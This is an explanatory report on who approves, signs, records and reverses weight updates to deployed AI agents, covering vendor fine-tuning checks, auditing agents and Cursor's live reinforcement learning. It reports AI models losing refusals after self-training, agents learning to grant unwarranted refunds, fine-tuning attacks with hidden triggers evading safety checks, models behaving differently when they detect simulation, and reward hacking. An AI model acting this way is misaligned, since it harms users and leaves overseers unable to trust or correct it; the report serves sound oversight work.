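# Who approves, signs and records changes to a deployed AI agent's weights

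## How a deployed agent's weights change, and what it means to approve, sign and record a change

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model pursues a task by taking actions, such as reading files, calling other programs and sending messages, and uses the results to choose its next step. A company tests an agent before deploying it, but those tests cover only the model as it was at the time. Some agents keep learning after deployment, which is called continual learning, and after enough of it the model in use is no longer the one that passed the tests. Someone then has to decide which changes may take effect, sign the files that contain them, record what changed, and undo the changes that turn out badly.

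### Weights, checkpoints and adapters

A language model is a large neural network whose responses depend on its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that the network multiplies and adds to turn an input into an output. Training sets these numbers in small steps. In each step, a program runs the model on a batch of examples, measures how far the results fall short of what the trainer wants, calculates which way to adjust each weight, and adjusts them all slightly. What the model learns is spread across the network, which makes an update hard to check. A rule such as "refuse to write malware" has no line of its own in the weights file, so comparing the file before and after a thousand steps shows that the numbers changed, but not what the model unlearned.

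A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment. Checkpoints of large models are big files, so an operator (the person or organisation that runs an agent for its own purposes) may instead train an adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of a fixed model. The best-known method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves a matrix of weights W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the running model uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold about 131,000, less than one per cent as many. The operator can attach or remove the adapter without changing W. Because the model behaves differently while the adapter is attached, the term "weight update" covers adapters too and means any change to the numbers the model runs on after the agent has gone into use.

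### Where updates come from

The simplest way to change a deployed agent's weights is to fine-tune it on logs of its work. Someone collects transcripts, keeps the good ones, perhaps corrects a few, and trains the model to produce more like them. Because people choose the examples, they can at least read what the model was trained on.

Reinforcement learning from user reactions does not need example answers. The trainer turns each reaction (a thumbs-up, an accepted edit, a complaint that the customer did not reopen) into a score and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The model learns whatever behaviour earns the reaction, even where the reaction is a poor measure of what the trainer wanted. This process can be fast. Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in agent, ships new versions of its Composer model several times a day.

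An agent can also start the training itself, by writing its own practice tasks, attempting them, scoring the attempts and training on the results. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, count a system as self-evolving only if some measure of success steers its changes, the changes persist across sessions, and the agent decides when and what to change without a person approving each step. They therefore exclude InstructGPT, which OpenAI tuned on human ratings. The mathematics of the update may be much the same in both cases, but a self-evolving agent doesn't need a person's approval between changes.

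Who can use these routes depends on who holds the weights. In a closed service, the model runs only on the servers of its vendor, the company that trained it, and users never get a copy of the weights. If the vendor publishes the weights for download (open weights), anyone with a copy can change that copy.

Much of what people call an agent's learning happens in the harness, meaning the instructions, tools, memory and control code that turn a model into an agent, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. For example, an agent can write itself a note and load it next time. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write software, sorts such changes by depth, from memory and skills through control code to the model's parameters. It finds that practical products favour the shallower two levels, which people can inspect and edit. Learning in the harness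 can still make an agent less safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B distil lessons from its own past work for three rounds. The model refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code without those lessons, but only 54.4% with them in its instructions. The weights never changed, so deleting the text file of lessons undoes the damage.

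### Five acts in one night's update

A furniture shop, for example, has a customer-service agent that answers questions about deliveries and refunds. The shop runs an open-weight model on its own servers, with an adapter, number 41, that it trained on its own conversations. At one o'clock on Tuesday morning, a training job gathers the previous day's conversations, keeps those that customers rated highly, and trains adapter 42, starting from 41.

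The job now proposes an update by putting the new file in a holding folder with a record of the weights' provenance: the parent adapter, the conversations, the training code and the account that ran the job. Adapter 42 does not answer customers yet. Zhou and colleagues also separate proposing an update from accepting it, using two equations. The first produces a candidate agent from the current agent, its actions and the feedback on them. The second makes the candidate the next agent if someone or something accepts it, and otherwise keeps the current one. The equations don't specify who or what accepts the candidate.

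To *approve* adapter 42 is to settle that question. The head of support might read its test results each morning and say yes or no. More likely, with an update every night, she sets thresholds once, such as a minimum number of correct answers about delivery times and a maximum number of refunds on a fixed set of old cases, and a program applies them. This check is called an admission gate. By writing the rule, she approves a class of updates, most of which she will never look at. Waiting a week to gather more evidence would make the check stronger but delay the use of whatever the new adapter has learned.

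Next the shop *signs* the adapter file. A program computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes, and signs it with the shop's private key. The server verifies the signature before loading the adapter and rejects the file if someone swapped it on the way. The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing project, among others, provides a standard format for this. A valid signature proves that the holder of the key vouched for exactly these bytes, but not that adapter 42 handles refunds sensibly. The shop can also sign a statement about the adapter, such as its test results, and this signed statement is called an attestation.

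To *record* a change is to log the digests of the adapter and its base model, the provenance, the test results, who or what approved the change, and when the adapter went into service, in a place the training job cannot alter. If a customer complains about a conversation on Wednesday afternoon, the shop can then look up which weights produced it.

On Thursday afternoon the head of support notices that refunds have doubled since Tuesday. To *reverse* the update, she performs a rollback by putting adapter 41 back into service, which takes a minute. Adapters 43 and 44 were built on 42 and keep its behavior, so she has to withdraw them too, along with anything useful they learned. The conversations from Tuesday to Thursday are full of generous refunds and happy customers, and if that night's job trains on them, the next adapter will learn the same behavior. She needs the record to know which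 conversations to leave out.

The refund story has some precedent. Shao and colleagues simulated a service agent on Qwen2.5-72B for 100 rounds, with a memory of past cases and the ratings they earned. Its behaviour on ten test queries stayed steady until round 60 and then collapsed. In the ten rounds before the collapse, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. That agent learned through memory, but a training job that selects highly rated conversations would be skewed by the same misleading ratings.

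One person or program may perform several of the five acts. If the account that trains the adapter also approves it, holds the signing key and can edit the log, a signature shows little more than that the job finished.

### Why weight changes are hard to govern

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, argues that trouble comes from a mismatch: the parts of an agent that most affect its behaviour are often the parts that people can least easily inspect. He divides a persistent agent into five layers and asks of each how fast it changes, how strongly it affects the rest, how easily people can reverse a change and how well they can see one. From these he calculates a governance load:

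load = rate of change × downstream effect × (1 − reversibility) ÷ (observability + 0.05)

| Layer | What it holds | Visibility of a change | What people can do | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Broad abilities from the first, general training | Only through behaviour | External evaluation | 0.07 |
| Post-training alignment | Refusals and other trained defaults | Only through behaviour | Safety evaluation of the model | 0.08 |
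| Self-narrative | Role prompts and files in which the agent describes itself | High | Compare versions, approve, revert | 0.02 |
| Memory | Stored experience and what the agent retrieves from it | Medium | Inspect contents, review what the agent treats as important | 0.61 |
| Weights and adapters | Training after deployment | Very low | Keep checkpoints, test behaviour, use external gates | 0.90 |

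For weights, the load is 0.20 × 1.00 × 0.90 ÷ 0.20, or 0.90. The self-narrative layer changes five times as often, but its load is about one-fortieth as large because anyone can read it and almost any edit can be reversed. Tallam presents the inputs as illustrative, chosen to make the trade-off explicit, so the scores restate his argument in numbers without adding evidence for it. The third layer is the easiest to govern, so difficulty does not rise with a layer's place in the list. The first two layers score low mainly because they hardly change once the agent is in use.

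The table doesn't show that pretraining, post-training alignment and later adaptation all shape the same network. A nightly update meant to make delivery messages more polite may therefore weaken the model's refusals, which are also stored in its weights. Unlike a prompt edit, which changes the agent's instructions, a weight update changes how the agent interprets every instruction it receives.

An operator who kept the earlier checkpoint can restore every byte of the weights, and detaching an adapter is easier still. It is harder to remove one bad lesson while keeping the good ones learned beside it, or to track down effects that have already spread to other parts of the system. Tallam's reversibility score of 0.10 for weights therefore needs some qualification, as does Lin and colleagues' remark that nobody can precisely roll back a weight change.

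Tallam tested that second difficulty by changing an agent's prompt and memory, not its weights. He gave an agent running on gpt-4.1-mini a self-description that favoured quick, decisive answers, let it accumulate memories under that description, and then restored the original cautious one. A second model scored the agent's answers to five risky workplace questions for decisiveness, from 1 to 7. The untouched agent scored 2.0, the edited agent with memories 7.0, and the restored agent 5.4, so 68% of the shift remained after the revert. Much of the change also persisted in a follow-up with two small models from different companies and 240 responses. Tallam concedes that this follow-up cannot separate the effect of memory from a model's ordinary sensitivity to any change in its context, because no condition both restored the description and cleared the memory. The results are weak evidence for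 a general law, but they illustrate why the furniture shop's rollback has to cover the logs as well as the adapter.

Tallam distinguishes authorisation to act from authorisation to become, which is useful for thinking about weight updates. Companies already manage authorisation to act, such as permission to issue refunds up to a certain sum. Permission to run the nightly training job is authorisation to become, and an operator can grant it without quite noticing. Tallam also holds that people should review an agent as often as its deepest changing layer changes, which for the shop means every night.

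### What self-training does to trained refusals

An update needs approval even when the data are clean and everyone involved is honest. The best reason is that, in experiments, models that trained themselves on harmless tasks became more likely to do harmful ones.

Shao and colleagues compared models before and after self-training by three published methods. In one of these, Absolute Zero, a single model alternates between setting itself small programming puzzles and solving them, while a Python interpreter checks the answers. The researchers tested the released versions of four Absolute Zero models, built on the general ("Base") and programming ("Coder") forms of Qwen2.5 at 7 and 14 billion parameters. They sent each model harmful requests from HarmBench (400 requests), HEx-PHI (300) and SALAD-Bench (about 21,000), and sent the Coder models another 160 requests for malicious software from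 RedCode-Gen. The table gives the share of safe answers or, for RedCode-Gen, of refusals.

| Model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | not tested |
| Base, 14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | not tested |
| Coder, 7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coder, 14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

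Every figure fell, though some only slightly. The smaller Base model's 2.7-point drop on HEx-PHI amounts to eight requests out of 300. The SALAD-Bench drops of 6 to 9 points rest on far more requests and are harder to attribute to chance. These models were also not very safe to begin with, so the experiment shows weak safeguards getting weaker. The decline was gradual when the group trained the two 7B models themselves for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps.

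The other two methods are more directly relevant to agents. AgentGen generates simulated environments and planning tasks and trains a model on them. After this training, Llama 3.1 70B behaved less safely on a 2,000-case agent benchmark. SEAgent trains a model to operate a computer through its screen, using a tutor program that makes the exercises harder as the agent improves. After training, the model completed 55.3% of 140 risky computer tasks unsafely, up from 39.5%. It began clicking on phishing websites, which it had avoided before. It became safer in one of the ten task categories, CAPTCHAs, but the figures for each category are rough because each contains few tasks.

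Shao and colleagues observed this erosion even when the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A plausible explanation is that training rewarded correct solutions but not continued refusal, so the weights behind refusals could drift.

Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 500 steps with Absolute Zero and, separately, with EVOL-RL. In EVOL-RL, a model improves at mathematics by generating several answers to each problem and learning from those that score above the group's average. The researchers measured how often the models refused the 520 harmful requests in the AdvBench test set. Under EVOL-RL, the refusal rate fell from 99.04% to 69.85% for Qwen, from 98.65% to 75.38% for Gemma and from 96.22% to 72.13% for Llama, an average loss of about 25 points. Absolute Zero produced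 the same pattern. Most of the loss, 15 to 20 points, came in the first 200 steps. After 5,000 steps, Gemma's refusal rate was 61.24%. The paper also gives 69.85% for a larger Gemma model, but that is identical to the Qwen figure and may be a copying error.

All of these are research loops, mostly on small open models, and neither group tested a commercial product. The experiments do not show what fine-tuning on a shop's conversations would do, and a vendor that mixes safety examples into every update may see no such decline. They show only that improvement on a harmless task is no evidence that the model still refuses harmful requests.

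Remedies have worked only in part. Shao and colleagues gave the 7B Base model extra safety training after its self-training, which raised its HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still short of the original 64.0%. Liu and colleagues intervened during training, penalising any update that moved the internal features most responsible for refusals, which were under 2% of the total. This kept refusals above 95% with little loss of mathematical skill, but the models also refused up to 18% of harmless requests. Their paper gives two different values for the strength of the penalty, 0.1 and 0.8. An operator who adopted either remedy would still need to measure refusals before deploying the model.

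Shao and colleagues recommend a safety test before any self-modified component goes live, an unalterable log of every modification, and a rollback that somebody has tried. The test needs a fixed point of comparison. Suppose the furniture shop's nightly job took five steps along the early part of the curve that Liu and colleagues measured. The agent's refusal rate would fall by about half a percentage point a night, or two or three requests out of 520. A test that compared each adapter with the previous night's and allowed a drop of one point would pass all of the first forty, by which time the refusal rate would have fallen 15 to 20 points. Tallam calls this compositional drift and advises checking an agent periodically against a baseline profile. For the shop, that baseline is the agent as it was when somebody last tested it in full.

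## Fine-tuning services: the customer proposes an update and the vendor checks it

The furniture shop could have trained its agent without ever holding the weights. With a fine-tuning service, a customer sends a vendor a file of example conversations, the vendor trains a version of its own model on them, and the customer uses that version over the internet like any other closed service. The shop would still propose each update by choosing the examples, but the vendor would run the training, test the result and decide whether to release it. Approval would rest partly with the vendor, which has no stake in the shop's refunds but a lot to lose if someone gets its model to give weapons advice.

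OpenAI runs such a service for its own models, and Microsoft runs one on its Azure cloud, largely for the same models.

### A job at OpenAI

The shop first writes its examples to a text file, one conversation per line, each with a customer's message and the answer the shop wanted. In its developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI asks for at least ten examples and recommends starting with 50. The examples can come from experts or from logs of past use. The shop uploads the file, by hand or through a program, and creates a job by choosing a starting model, the file and a training method. The starting model can be one the shop tuned earlier, so updates can build on one another, as the nightly adapters did. OpenAI explains the required file format in the guide, but not how it screens the contents.

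Training makes one or more full passes, called epochs, through the file. OpenAI saves a checkpoint at the end of each epoch and keeps the last three, so if the model starts to memorise the examples in later epochs, the customer can use an earlier version.

When training ends, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories of harm, including hate, violence, instructions for self-harm, advice on illicit acts, propaganda and sexual content involving minors. Each category has its own pass mark. If too many answers in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which category it failed. The customer can look up the results by category, add training examples that show better behaviour, and run a new job. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company tests every fine-tuned model.

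The vendor wrote the rule that decides whether an update is admitted. None of the 13 categories would rule out a model that grants every refund, so the shop has to test for that itself. OpenAI advises customers to build their own tests before training, because otherwise they can't tell whether the tuned model is better than the original.

A model that passes the vendor's checks gets its own name, which the shop's software uses to request it. To reverse an update, the shop switches back to the previous model's name. The shop can identify a model only by its name. It never receives the weights file, so it cannot compute a digest or verify a signature, and it has to trust that the name will keep referring to the same weights.

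Access to a checkpoint is managed separately from training. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning*, a reference for the company's command-line tool, describes commands that create, list and delete permissions on a particular checkpoint, so someone can share a checkpoint and later withdraw access. Other commands pause, resume or cancel a job.

### The same job on Azure

Microsoft checks fine-tuning jobs both before and after training, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. It first screens the training file for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, and the job fails before training starts if such content exceeds a set severity. After training, Microsoft holds simulated conversations with the new model and measures how often the answers are harmful in the same four areas. If the rate is above the acceptable level,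 the customer cannot deploy the model. The customer is not charged for a job that fails either check and cannot change the thresholds, even if it has set up its own content filters elsewhere on Azure.

Microsoft does not store the training data for these evaluations and logs only the final result, deployable or not deployable. This helps protect the customer's privacy, but a model that passed easily gets the same entry as one that barely passed, so a reviewer could not tell from a year of entries that the margin had been shrinking.

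Microsoft also divides the work inside the customer's company. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, a person with the User role on Foundry, its platform for building with AI models, may train a model, but only someone with the Owner role or an equivalent permission may deploy it. In the furniture shop, a data analyst could propose adapter 42, and the head of support would have to deploy it. If she turns on automatic deployment when the job starts, she approves the update before it exists, and the model goes live as soon as training finishes successfully. The only check before customers use the model is then the vendor's evaluation, which does not test refunds.

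The last three checkpoints remain available for deployment, and a customer can copy them to another of its Azure subscriptions. Pausing a job also produces a checkpoint, which the customer can deploy only after the safety evaluation has finished. Microsoft deletes a deployment that has received no calls for 15 days. The model itself remains available, but a customer that keeps an earlier version for rollback may have to deploy it again before using it.

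### Who can still start a job

Both services are closing, OpenAI's sooner. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of retirements, sets out three steps. On 7 May 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it did the same for those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. On 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting new jobs from everyone else. Customers can use supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, only with the GPT-4.1 family, released in April 2025.

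Microsoft has kept fine-tuning available for longer. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post on the company's blog, Microsoft employee davevoutila (2026) promised existing customers further training on the two GPT-4o models and gave new customers until 31 March to start. By June, Microsoft had tied the cut-off for new customers to the retirement of each base model, which fell in October. The table combines the two companies' schedules.

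| Model | OpenAI: new jobs | Azure: new customers | Azure: existing customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 | Until 14 October 2026 | At least until 14 April 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Tuned versions shut down on 23 October 2026 | Until 14 October 2026 | At least until 14 April 2027 |
| o4-mini | Tuned versions shut down on 23 October 2026 | Until 16 October 2026 | At least until 16 April 2027 |
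| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Closed | Until 1 October 2026 | At least until 1 April 2027 |

On that schedule, a company that has never fine-tuned an OpenAI model can start only on Azure. It must start by 14 October 2026 for the GPT-4.1 family or by 16 October for o4-mini. After that, it could still fine-tune open models, such as Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-20b, through Microsoft's public preview. A private preview of GPT-5 fine-tuning existed in May.

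Closure also affects models that customers have already trained. OpenAI keeps a fine-tuned model running only until it retires the base model. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a customer with models built on GPT-4.1 mini asked whether the money spent on them would be wasted when the base model was retired. In effect it would, since no one outside OpenAI holds the weights. Owners of tuned GPT-4.1 nano models have until 23 October, and OpenAI recommends GPT-5.4 nano, an untuned model, as the replacement. Switching changes their agents more than any training job would, and OpenAI chose both the change and its date. Customers also lose every earlier version they might have wanted to restore. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or legal compliance requires it to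 act sooner.

### The ten-example result of 2023

OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023. Within weeks, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that ten training examples, costing under $0.20, had undone the model's safeguards, so that it answered harmful requests it had previously refused. They also found that ordinary, well-meant training data could weaken refusals, though less severely. Self-training on harmless tasks had a similar effect in Shao and colleagues' experiments.

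By 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft were both testing the finished model as well as the training file. Checking training examples one at a time can still miss harm that arises only from the dataset as a whole, and a general test of the finished model can miss harm that appears only in response to particular questions.

### An agent that audits fine-tuning jobs

The best measurement of what a stronger gate could do comes from Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*. They gave the job of checking to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, set up as an agent with tools. Before a fine-tuned model goes into service, the agent investigates for as many turns as it likes and then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10, with its reasons. It can see three things: the training file, the model before training and the model after. Its tools let it

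- read training examples one by one;
- get a summary of the whole file, written by a smaller model that has gone through all of it in chunks;
- put the same question to both models and compare the answers;
- run Python code;
- run a standard set of 330 harmful requests against either model;
- run that set again in a form adapted to whatever it noticed in the training file.

The last tool matters most because an attacker can train a model to misbehave only when prompted in a certain way. Testing the finished model with ordinary harmful requests may not reveal this, but an auditor that has read the training data can guess what kind of prompt triggers the misbehavior and try it.

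Egler and colleagues trained 13 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, starting from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Eight reproduced published attacks, including one from the 2023 paper on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The group first confirmed that each attack worked, and all eight had evaded the existing defences. The other five models were harmless. Two were trained on general instructions and helpful answers, one on material about proteins and disease, one on Kashmiri text, and one on deliberately insecure code written for teaching. The auditor examined every model 20 times with each selection of tools, for a total of 160 audits of attacks and 100 of harmless models per selection. The whole study included more than 1,400 audits.

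With all its tools, the auditor caught 56.2% of the attacks (about 90 of 160 audits) while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless audits. The table shows how the catch rate varied with the tools and the false positive rate allowed.

| What the auditor could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training file only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
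| Training file and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, with the adapted requests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Training file and questions, ten audits and a supervising auditor | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The first row, which is closest to what a vendor does when it tests only the finished model, shows poor results. Reading the file helps more than any other single tool. Adding tools does not always help. The full set has the best figure at 1%, but that falls to 6.2% if the vendor allows no false alarms, because some harmless models also received very high scores. In the last row, ten auditors work separately, and an eleventh reads their reports and investigates further before scoring. This catches nearly half the attacks with no false alarms, using only two kinds of evidence. The group didn't try it with the full set.

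The auditor caught every attack at least some of the time. It could often explain what the attacker had intended, which a human reviewer could not learn from a score alone. It did worst on an attack whose training data contained no readable sign of harm. Egler and colleagues tried to distract the auditor with irrelevant material and failed, but they expect a more skilful attacker to succeed. A simple audit took several minutes and cost about $1, against an average of $120 for the training job. With OpenAI's o3 as the auditor, the detection rate in the simpler set-up was close to Sonnet 4's (16.6% against 20.3%, at a 1% false positive rate), while Qwen 2.5 72B mostly failed to bring out the harmful behaviour.

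The 56.2% detection rate comes from attacks chosen to be hard, so it is not the share of all harmful jobs that such an auditor would catch. A vendor's ordinary filters may already catch cruder attacks. The false positive rate is less certain, because one false alarm in 100 audits is compatible with a true rate of about 5%, and those audits covered only five harmless models. The group also chose the threshold, a score of 9, using the same audits it reported results on, whereas a vendor would have to set it beforehand.

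### Ten harmful jobs in ten thousand

How useful an auditor with a 56% catch rate and a 1% false alarm rate is depends on how many jobs are harmful. If we assume that ten of a vendor's 10,000 jobs are harmful, the auditor would catch about six of them (56.2%) and miss four. It would also flag about 100 of the 9,990 harmless jobs (1%), so roughly one in eighteen of the 106 flagged jobs would be harmful.

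If the vendor blocks every job the auditor flags, it turns away 100 honest customers to stop six attackers. If people review the flagged jobs instead, they have a manageable 106 to check. The auditor is therefore a reasonable way to choose which jobs a person reviews, but a bad way to decide which customers to refuse. If harmful jobs were more common, say 100 in 10,000, the auditor would catch 56 and wrongly flag 99, so more than a third of its alarms would be correct. If harmful jobs stay rare but the actual false alarm rate is 5%, the vendor would flag 500 harmless jobs to catch the same six attackers.

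An attacker can also try again. If each attempt independently had a 56.2% chance of failing, at least one of three would get through 82% of the time. The real odds would differ, because some attacks are much easier to catch than others and a vendor can close an account after the first flag. Still, the possibility that a retry succeeds is a reason to treat a flag as information about the customer as well as the file.

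### What a refused customer learns

According to Microsoft, the message for a rejected training file lists the kinds of harm, such as hate or violence, followed by a request to fix the data and try again. It does not identify the offending lines. An honest customer, such as a shop with 5,000 conversations in its file, would have to guess which ones caused the rejection. A harmless complaint about a collapsing wardrobe, for example, could have been flagged as violence.

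A flag also doesn't mean that the customer did something wrong. Egler and colleagues ran their training data through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which scores single pieces of text. It flagged nothing in most of the attack datasets. The most flags came from two datasets that drew on HelpSteer, Nvidia's public collection of helpful answers, of which the tool flagged 10.75%. One flagged example was a reflection on what death is. In the dataset that mixed harmful examples into HelpSteer, none of the flagged lines was one of the harmful examples. The auditing agent gave high risk scores to the model trained on proteins and disease because it mistook the data for false medical information. A laboratory with a good reason to train such a model would have ended up in the pile of 100.

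An unchanged dataset can also pass at one time and fail at another. Egler and colleagues audited every model 20 times because the scores varied between audits. Training can vary too. Microsoft warns that repeating a job with identical settings may, in rare cases, give a different result. The vendor may also change its test questions or thresholds between jobs. A customer whose file passed in the spring and was refused in the autumn receives only a list of categories, so it can't tell which of these causes was responsible.

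Vendors have a reason to keep their exact criteria secret, since an attacker who knew the threshold for failing could tune a model to score just under it. That reason covers the test questions and perhaps the thresholds, but not the date the vendor last changed them. If each verdict included the version number of the rules in force and the model's score in every category, customers could tell whether a result changed because of their own data or because of the vendor's standard, and an attacker would learn little. OpenAI partly does this by letting customers see results by category. For now, an operator whose update process relies on such a check can record that its agent was approved, but not which criteria it met.

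### From an uploaded file to a stream

When an agent learns from its own work, a program picks training examples from the conversations that arrive all day, and no person assembles the file, reads it over or starts the training. The operator can still follow some of the vendors' practice. The shop's one o'clock job can write the day's selection to a file before it trains, compute a digest of the file, check its content and test the finished adapter. Even a system that adjusts its weights after every few reactions can do this if its operator makes it stop at intervals and save a checkpoint. Cost is no obstacle, because a simple audit every night would come to about $365 a year.

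False alarms are less of a problem for an operator than for a vendor. A vendor searches for a few attackers among thousands of customers, whereas an operator checks one agent whose refusals may well be weakening. If 30 of a year's 365 nightly updates did real damage, an auditor with the measured detection and false-alarm rates would catch about 17 and raise three or four false alarms, so most of its warnings would be correct. These rates may not hold for an operator, though, because Egler and colleagues measured them on deliberate attacks with strong effects. The damage a learning agent is most likely to suffer is a slight, unintended weakening of its safeguards, which they name as an unsolved problem.

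Their auditor also relies on a starting model that it can assume to be safe. A vendor can use the model it released, but the shop has to use the last fully tested version, not the previous night's adapter. Fixed pass marks like those OpenAI and Microsoft use don't need this baseline because they stay the same when the model gets worse, but they let the model gradually get worse until it only just passes before anyone objects.

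In a fine-tuning service, one account holder supplies the data, so the vendor knows whom to question or shut out. The text in the furniture shop's log comes from thousands of strangers, none of whom has agreed to anything about training. Someone who wants the agent to grant refunds doesn't need a fine-tuning account, only a few conversations with a high rating at the end of each. Each conversation can look harmless on its own, and they can be spread over weeks, so checking one night's file at a time has the same weakness as checking one example at a time. An operator would also have to audit longer stretches of the log and record which customer each conversation came from.

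A shop that trains its own adapter also has no outside party to check the update. The vendor of a hosted model can refuse an update against the shop's wishes, and it has nothing to gain from the refunds. With its own adapter, the shop has the same people propose the update, write the test and decide whether it passed, and if the weights are a downloaded copy, no vendor can check them. As OpenAI and Microsoft close their services to newcomers, more operators who want an agent that learns will be in that position. The vendor of a closed service can also update the model from its users' data without any customer asking. In that case the vendor collects the data, trains the model and approves the result, and the customers receive the new version.

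## Cursor's Composer: a vendor that updates its agent several times a day

Cursor trains two of the models in its code editor, Tab and Composer, on the reactions of the people who use them. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit. Composer is the editor's agent, which reads files, runs commands and changes code.

### Tab, where the method started

Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day. If the model is confident enough, it shows a suggestion, which the user accepts by pressing the Tab key. Unwanted suggestions interrupt people, so the model has to learn when to show nothing.

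*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains the training with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. The model therefore scores highest by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The reward Cursor actually uses also accounts for a suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code.

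Cursor uses a policy gradient to turn rewards into weight changes. For each suggestion, a program calculates which small change to the weights would make that suggestion more likely, multiplies the change by the reward, and averages the results over all suggestions. The average is reliable only if the suggestions came from the model being updated. After an update, the old data come from an earlier model, so Cursor has to deploy the new checkpoint to users before it can calculate the next change. In September 2025, deploying a checkpoint and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

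Most companies release a model after they finish training it. Cursor releases Composer as part of training, so delaying a release to check it also delays the training.

The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the higher rate came almost entirely from fewer rejected suggestions.

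### The five-hour loop

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the same approach for Composer (RL is short for reinforcement learning). Cursor serves a checkpoint to users and collects billions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, from their sessions. Programs convert the users' responses into rewards. The trainer updates all of the model's weights, so there is no separate adapter to detach later. Cursor then tests the new checkpoint for significant regressions with its evaluation suites and deploys it if the results are good. A cycle takes about five hours.

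Cursor does much more of Composer's training in simulated coding sessions than in live ones. Simulating the programmer's computer is fairly easy, but simulating the programmer is not, and live sessions make that unnecessary. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, added that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in it.

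Live sessions give a noisier training signal than simulation and need very large batches, because each live request produces only one attempt. In simulation, the trainer can have a model try the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts. Failed live attempts also reach customers, instead of just wasting some computing time. Cassano said that a model has to be good before it enters the live loop, since people won't use a bad one and would give no feedback on it.

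The evaluation Jackson and colleagues name is CursorBench, which consists of tasks from the working sessions of Cursor's own engineers. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks, and the requests are shorter and vaguer, as real ones tend to be. CursorBench also covers code quality, efficiency and the agent's behaviour towards the user. This makes it a good test of whether a new checkpoint still writes useful code, but it doesn't test whether the agent still refuses to write malware, a safeguard that harmless training weakened in Shao and colleagues' experiments.

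Jackson and colleagues do not define a significant regression or say who set the limits. They also do not say whether a person ever looks at the results before deployment.

### What the A/B test measured

For Composer 1.5, Cursor ran an A/B test, which gives different groups of users different versions and compares the results. Edits from the improved version stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency, the delay before the agent responds, fell by 10.3%.

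These are useful measures of whether people got on well with the agent, but not of whether the code was correct or secure, because a programmer can keep an edit without noticing the security hole in it. Dissatisfied messages can become rarer because answers improved or because unhappy users gave up without writing. Faster responses may also have made people more patient with the agent's other faults. Jackson and colleagues give no group sizes, duration or margins of error, and do not say whether the percentages are relative. If the percentages are relative, users who had kept 70% of edits, for example, would now keep about 71.6%.

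It is also unclear how independent the test was of the training. If Cursor rewards the model when users keep its edits, a rise in kept edits shows that the training worked as intended, but it is weaker evidence that kept edits were the right thing to reward. In the Sequoia interview, Cassano declined to describe the reward signal.

### Two reward hacks

Reward hacking is earning a high reward in a way the trainer did not intend. Jackson and colleagues disclosed two cases in Composer's live training.

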